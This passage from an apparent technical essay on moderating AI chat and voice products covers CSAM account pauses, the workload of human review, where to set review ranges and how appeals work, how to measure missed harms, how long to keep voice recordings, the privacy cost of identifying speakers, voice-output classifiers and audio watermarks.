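When ChatGPT detects an attempt to find or create child abuse material, it now shows a warning, removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours, while specialist help stays available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure and a report to the authorities. OpenAI already banned repeat offenders permanently, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026), so the pause adds a milder first step. Press reports describe the pause as following directly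 from a flag and don't mention a human check in between.

Human review takes a lot of time. In the earlier example of a million prompts, 1,000 of them harmful, a screen with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate raises 10,890 flags. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each takes about 91 hours. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% at the same recall reduces this to about 16 hours. Recordings are slower to review than text because reviewers can't skim them, so a voice product may have to send only some of its flags to people.

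Ranjan and colleagues suggest sending a recording to a human reviewer if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6. That range doesn't fit their default threshold of 0.2. A recording that scored 0.3 would count as malicious without human review, while a more suspicious one that scored 0.5 would go to a reviewer. The review range should surround the threshold, for example from 0.1 to 0.4.

An appeal works only if the user knows what the flag was for. Removing the conversation can make appealing harder, because the user may no longer be able to point to the sentence that was flagged. The operator can keep a restricted copy until the appeal period ends, show the user which rule applied, and give the case to someone who didn't make the first decision. For speech, that person should have the recording as well as the transcript, because the dispute may be about a misheard word or a joke.

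Successful appeals show the operator some of its false alarms but none of its misses. Random checks find few misses. In the example above, 100 of the 989,110 prompts the screen passes are harmful, so a reviewer would have to check about 10,000 to find one. The reviewer should find more by checking messages that scored just below the threshold. The operator can also add test recordings of known harmful requests to the traffic and count how many the screen catches.

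### Keeping recordings and recognising speakers

A voice recording reveals more than a transcript of the same words. It can identify the speaker, and it may suggest their age, accent or state of health. An operator that stores every message for possible review builds a collection of its users' voices, almost all from people who did nothing wrong. The operator could instead screen each recording in memory, keep the score and the decision, and store the audio only for flagged messages, and only until the appeal period ends.

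Rules about who is speaking create a sharper conflict because enforcing them can require identifying people by voice. OpenAI treats such identification as a privacy and surveillance risk and trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for it. Correct refusals rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one. But AudioGuard has to identify public figures by voice so that operators can enforce rules on impersonation. Kang and colleagues themselves call for more study of how detecting speaker attributes affects privacy and fairness.

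Some voice checks work without identifying the speaker. GPT-4o is meant to speak only in a few approved voices, and OpenAI built a classifier that compares the output with the approved voice while the model is talking. It caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's tests, with a precision of 96% in English and 95% in other languages, so about one flag in 20 to 25 was wrong. A wrong flag could end a harmless conversation, and OpenAI acknowledged that this happened more than necessary in languages other than English.

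Watermarks are another way to detect some fake voices without identifying anyone. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) announced that supported audio from the model has carried an inaudible mark since July 31, and developers can check files for it. An operator could flag a recording presented as a politician's speech if it contains the mark. Most cloned voices come from other software, though, so a missing mark doesn't show that a recording is genuine.

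Converting inputs to vectors before storing or sharing them can also protect privacy, but less so for voices. Google's Content Safety API has a model that works on numerical representations of images instead of the images themselves. Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* says this protects privacy better and reduces delay. But AudioGuard's sound detector uses vectors from an encoder designed to tell speakers apart. Someone could use stored vectors to recognise a user without hearing the recording, so an operator should delete them on the same schedule as the recordings.
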